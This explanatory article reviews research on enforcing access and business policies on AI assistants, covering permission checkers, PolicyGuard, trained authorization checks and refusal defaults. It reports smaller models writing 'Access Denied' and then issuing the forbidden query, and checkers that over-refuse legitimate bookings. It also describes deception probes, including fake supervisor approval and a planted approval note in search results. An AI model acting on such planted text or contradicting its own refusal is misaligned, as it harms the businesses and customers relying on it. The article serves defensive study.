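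They scored refusals with F1, which combines precision (the share of refusals that were correct) with recall (the share of forbidden requests that the system refused). Without worked examples in the prompt, the checker raised the scores of all four models on both collections. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 0.80 to 0.88 on Spider and from 0.70 to 0.85 on BIRD. But with worked examples, GPT-4o-mini did better without the checker. Fine-tuning gave the best score on Spider, 0.93 for Mistral-7B, but that model had trained on Spider and scored only 0.66 on BIRD.

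The false-permit rates are harder to interpret. Klisura and colleagues report them for BIRD policies in three length groups, averaging about 2,700, 8,000 and 22,700 characters. The table lists them beside the share of forbidden requests each system must have permitted, calculated from its recall.

| System | Measure (%) | Short policy | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone, with examples | Reported false permits | 12.8 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
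| | Calculated from recall | 8.2 | 11.8 | 31.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checker | Reported false permits | 5.5 | 17.3 | 33.0 |
| | Calculated from recall | 5.0 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | Reported false permits | 8.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| | Calculated from recall | 10.0 | 19.0 | 52.5 |

On long policies, the checker can't have both refused 97.4% of forbidden requests and permitted 33% of them, so the 33% must use a different denominator, perhaps the requests that the checker permitted. If the 97.4% recall is right, the checker still refused nearly all forbidden requests but became much less useful, because 47% of its refusals were mistakes. The fine-tuned model's results for long policies are also inconsistent, since the F1 score lies outside the range that its precision and recall allow. The figures do still support the conclusion that the systems became less reliable as the policy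 grew.

These models are several generations old, and newer ones would probably do better. But Klisura and colleagues produced the answer key with ordinary code that compared each query with the role's permissions, and that code made no mistakes. Databases have had this check built in for decades, and a company can switch it on for a condition like this one.

Smaller models in the study sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query anyway, which is another reason to check the action instead of the reply.

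### Asking another model to check

Code can't easily check whether a customer has agreed to a booking in conversation, so PolicyGuard, Kang and colleagues' system, gives such questions to a second model. Whenever the agent tries to make a change, such as booking or cancelling a flight, PolicyGuard pauses the action. The second model reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for that type of action. It then lets the action through or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing.

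The checker needs the conversation because identical actions can be right or wrong depending on what came before. Let p be the probability that an action complies with the policy, given the action and everything that preceded it. Kang and colleagues prove that a checker that sees only the action can't get its expected squared error below

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | action)]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, and the second is the uncertainty added by not seeing that history. Suppose an agent makes many identical bookings, 80% of them after the customer agreed and 20% without asking. With the history, p is always 1 or 0, so the first term is zero. The second is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A checker without the history has to either pass all the bookings and be wrong about 20% of them, or block them all and be wrong about 80%.

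PolicyGuard was tested on 50 airline tasks with simulated customers. The agent should refuse in 24 of them and act in the other 26, after following the right steps. The same model served as both agent and checker. The comparison system was ToolGuard, an existing system that turns a written policy into code that can query the database but can't see the conversation. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent got right in all four attempts.

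| Agent | Refusals: no checker | Refusals: ToolGuard | Refusals: PolicyGuard | Actions: no checker | Actions: ToolGuard | Actions: PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 75.0 | 87.5 | 100 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.8 | 100 | 100 | 50.0 | 19.2 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0 | 79.2 | 100 | 23.1 | 11.5 | 23.1 |

PolicyGuard made refusals more reliable without reducing the number of legitimate actions. ToolGuard blocked so many legitimate actions that Sonnet and Gemini did worse overall than with no checker. Its messages to the agent were also fixed in advance, and agents often responded by blindly retrying. This is evidence against automatically converting a whole policy into code that has no access to the conversation, but not against coding only the rules that can be checked against records, which nobody tested here.

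A perfect score on 24 tasks is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. The gain also didn't carry over to a set of telecom tasks, where GPT 5.4 handled 8 of 88 refusals reliably without the checker and 9 with it, possibly because the checker acts only when the agent tries to change something and can't correct other mistakes. For the same reason, it doesn't stop an agent from promising a refund that the policy forbids, and a customer who has that promise in writing may expect the shop to keep it.

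Kang and colleagues also tried three kinds of deception on the 24 refusal tasks, using GPT 5.4. In the first, the customer claimed that a supervisor had already approved the request. In the second, the customer claimed to have completed the required checks earlier. In the third, the researchers planted a note of advance approval for the account in the agent's search results.

| Tasks refused in all four attempts, out of 24 | No deception | Supervisor's approval | Earlier checks | Planted note |
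|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 18 | 18 | 17 | 16 |
| PolicyGuard | 24 | 21 | 23 | 22 |

PolicyGuard's refusal accuracy fell under each of these probes, although the paper's abstract says that it "preserves its refusal accuracy." Accuracy still stayed well above the agent's accuracy without a checker. The researchers credit an instruction telling the checker to trust only values that tools had confirmed. That instruction didn't cover the planted note, which arrived through a tool. Even so, forbidden changes went through in only 2 of 96 attempts, compared with 11 without the checker, and the note didn't seem to cause either one. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the results are little evidence of how the checker would perform against an adversary who keeps trying new wording.

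The checker's mistakes show that it should not have been responsible for verifying whether a payment covered the cost or a flight existed. It approved one payment because the agent falsely said a $200 gift card covered the cost, and a booking because the agent falsely said a certain flight existed. The airline's database rejected both actions, so neither took effect.

The checklist, which a model had written from the policy, had errors too. The researchers compared it with the policy and found that it stated 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, stated 8 partly and omitted 1. The missing requirement forbids changing cabin class after the customer has flown part of the trip. The checklist also gave some customers three free bags instead of four. A company that generates checks this way, whether as a checklist or as code, needs a person to compare them with the original policy.

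Checking also added an average of 13 seconds per task with GPT 5.4 and 45 seconds with Gemini. A smaller checker removed nearly all of the delay with GPT 5.4, but the number of tasks reliably refused fell from 24 to 22.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose a shop receives 10,000 refund requests for orders that are too old. The assistant wrongly permits 5% of them, or 500. A separate checker, given all 10,000, would miss 2%, or 200. The number of improper refunds depends on how far these two groups overlap:

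P(both fail) = P(assistant fails) × P(checker fails, given that the assistant failed)

If the errors are independent, the checker misses 2% of the assistant's 500 mistakes, so 10 improper refunds go through, a rate of 0.1%. If the checker's 200 misses are all among the assistant's 500 mistakes, then 200 improper refunds go through, a rate of 2%. The same two error rates can therefore give results that differ by a factor of 20.

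The assistant and the checker tend to fail on the same cases when they rely on the same evidence. If both read a customer's false claim and neither sees the order record, one convincing lie can deceive both. Using a different model as the checker may help a little, but giving the checker different evidence should help more. A database lookup can fail because somebody entered the wrong date, but a persuasive customer doesn't make that error more likely.

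A checker can help even when it is the same model as the one it checks. In Kang and colleagues' airline tests, GPT 5.4 refused reliably in 18 of 24 tasks on its own and in 20 when it had to review its own actions using the policy and checklist. With a separate copy of GPT 5.4 as the checker, it refused reliably in all 24. So the two copies didn't always make the same mistakes, at least on honest requests.

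A shop can measure the overlap by running the paired refund cases through the whole system and counting improper refunds. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 old orders with no improper refunds. Multiplying the two error rates needs far fewer cases, but it assumes that the errors are independent, which is what the shop is trying to establish. Even if the measured rate is low, an adversary who finds one request that gets past both the model and the outside check can send it again.

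The checker also adds its own false refusals to the assistant's. If the assistant wrongly declines 10% of valid requests and the checker blocks 3% of the rest, together they refuse 12.7% of valid requests (1 − 0.90 × 0.97).

### Training the check into the model

An outside check works best when there is a separate action or piece of data to control. It is harder to apply when the restricted information is in the model's own weights, because outside software can't remove that information for some users and leave it for others. For this case, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, trained models to write out a permission check before answering or refusing. The system prompt lists the user's permissions, and the model writes which permission the question needs, which ones the user has and whether they match.

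They trained three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, using eight kinds of jailbreak. When the user had the wrong permission, no attack succeeded more than 0.3% of the time. When the user had no permission at all, the two larger models resisted the attacks equally well, but the smallest still answered up to 9% of the time. The method also reduced performance for authorized users. On a general exam, Mistral-7B scored 57.0%, compared with 67.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

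The written check resembles a gate, since it is in a known place and changing it changes the answer. When the researchers inserted a false mismatch into the smallest model's check, refusals of authorized users rose from 0% to 100%. They don't report the effect of inserting a false match, which matters more for security. If that makes the model answer unauthorized users just as reliably, an adversary only needs to get the model to write a false match.

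In a two-dimensional plot, the model's activations for authorized and unauthorized requests overlapped at the end of the prompt but separated by the end of the written check. This suggests that the model may reach its verdict while writing the check, though activations can contain information that such a plot doesn't show. For a model like this, a monitor that runs at the end of the prompt might read the activations too early.

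Training may also help when a user should see only part of a document. *Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape et al., 2026) studies records that mix public and confidential facts, such as a company report from which an intern may learn that sales rose but not which acquisitions are planned. A check that only allows or refuses answers doesn't limit the detail in those it allows. With such a check, 50% to 63% of answers revealed at least one fact that the user wasn't allowed to see. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the right amount of detail for the user's role and penalized leaks cut this rate to between 6% and 38%, depending on the model and the type of record.

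Even 6% is too high for a fact that must stay secret. If software can separate the confidential parts of a record, it is safer to remove them before the record reaches the model. Srivastav and colleagues argue that large organizations often can't do this because their documents mix sensitive and ordinary facts in the same passages. Their method would suit cases where a leak is undesirable but tolerable. It also sets the disclosure policy during training, so adding a role could require retraining.

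Both methods train the model to act on a role or set of permissions that other software has already established, so they still require a login.

### What happens when the condition is unclear

Developers can write the same rule with either of two defaults. "Refuse unless verified" requires evidence that the condition holds, while "allow unless flagged" requires evidence that something is wrong. The two defaults give the same result when the facts are clear.

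| Situation | Refuse unless verified | Allow unless flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The order is 12 days old | Refund | Refund |
| The order is 45 days old | Decline | Decline |
| The order has no date on file | Decline | Refund |
| The check crashes or never runs | Decline | Refund |
| Added text makes a checker overlook the date | Decline | Refund |

The last row shows the difference that Xue and colleagues' theory predicts. An adversary can get past "allow unless flagged" by hiding a fact, but needs a false confirmation to get past "refuse unless verified". Either default is only as reliable as the model when it is written in a prompt, but software around the model can enforce it.

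That software can also have a default its developers didn't intend. Klisura and colleagues' system runs a query only if the checker ends its answer with the word "ALLOWED", so it treats an answer that breaks off halfway as a refusal. In Kang and colleagues' condensed code, the software stops an action only if the checker returns a warning. If the checker returns no verdict, the action goes ahead unless another part of the program treats a missing verdict as a warning. Kang and colleagues note that companies can make the system block actions when the checker fails.

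The better default depends on what the two errors cost. Let p be the probability that the condition isn't met in an unclear case, F the cost of a false permit and R the cost of a false refusal. Refusing is cheaper on average when pF is greater than (1 − p)R, which means when

p > R / (R + F)

If an improper refund costs the shop $50 and wrongly turning away a customer costs it $10, the shop should decline unclear cases when more than about 17% (10/60) of them are invalid. If disclosing a record to a stranger costs $10,000 and an unnecessary delay costs $10, it should refuse when the chance that the person is a stranger exceeds 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but when costs differ this much, one company might sensibly use different defaults for its two rules.

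However, p isn't fixed. If customers learn that orders without a date always get a refund, more of them will find ways to make the date unclear. Handing unclear cases to a person lowers R, because an entitled customer then loses some time instead of the refund.

### Claims that nobody can check

A user who asks a dangerous question may say that it is for research. The model can't verify this, and neither can a separate checker that reads the same message. If the claim unlocks the answer, anyone can get the answer by making the claim. In effect, the developer is choosing one response for everybody who might send that message.

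The comparison of harms still applies, with p as the share of those people who would misuse the answer. If one in 1,000 would, refusing is the better policy only when a misuse does more than 999 times as much harm as an unnecessary refusal. That is implausible for most questions about household chemicals, but easy to believe for instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's published policy for its Claude models, treats these extremes differently. It asks Claude to withhold content that would give real help to people trying to make such weapons, even if the user probably has a legitimate reason, such as vaccine research. The stated purpose makes no difference, so the model doesn't have to judge it. For ordinary requests, the document is closer to "allow unless flagged". It warns against citing unlikely harms or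 needlessly assuming bad intent, and asks Claude not to help people who have clearly shown that they intend to harm others.

Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. But they think clear rules make most sense when errors would be severe, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when having no firm commitment would reward manipulation. A refund limit could meet the last condition even though the sums are small, because customers have a reason to keep arguing if arguing sometimes works.

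An August update to OpenAI's Model Spec clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). These would seem to include a customer's unsupported statement that an order is 12 days old. Such guidance can make a model more careful about these claims, but it gives the model no new evidence. The Model Spec's extra safeguards for users under 18 have a similar difficulty, because a chat alone can't prove a user's age.

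A company can sometimes replace the user's claim with something code can check. For example, it could offer detailed drug information only to accounts with a verified medical licence. This excludes nurses who haven't registered, and it doesn't show what a registered nurse will do with the information.

### The objection about exceptions

Rigid checks can block people the rule was never meant to exclude. A customer who spent the last week of the refund period in hospital might ask for a refund on day 31. A human assistant would probably agree, but the code would reject the request. Askell and Carlsmith write more generally that rules often fail to anticipate every situation and can lead to bad results when people follow them rigidly.

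The airline tests partly support this objection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably completed half of the legitimate actions without a checker and less than a fifth with ToolGuard. A model-based checker can be rigid too. In one task, PolicyGuard blocked a change because the customer had agreed in a full sentence instead of with the single word "yes". Gemini succeeded at that task in one of four attempts with the checker and in all four without it.

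The best reply is that a company can put exceptions into the system as well. A manager who hears about the hospital stay can log in and approve the refund, and the software can then require

(order under 30 days old) or (a manager's approval on file)

This also deals with the customer who claims that a supervisor has already approved the request. The assistant doesn't have to decide whether to believe the claim, because the approval is either on file or not. The arrangement takes staff time, though, and people can also fall for a false story.

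A shop might reasonably decide that small exceptions aren't worth a manager's attention and let the assistant grant goodwill refunds at its own discretion, with code limiting them to $20 per account per year. The assistant would sometimes misjudge a customer's story, but even someone with 100 accounts who could deceive it every time would get at most $2,000 a year.
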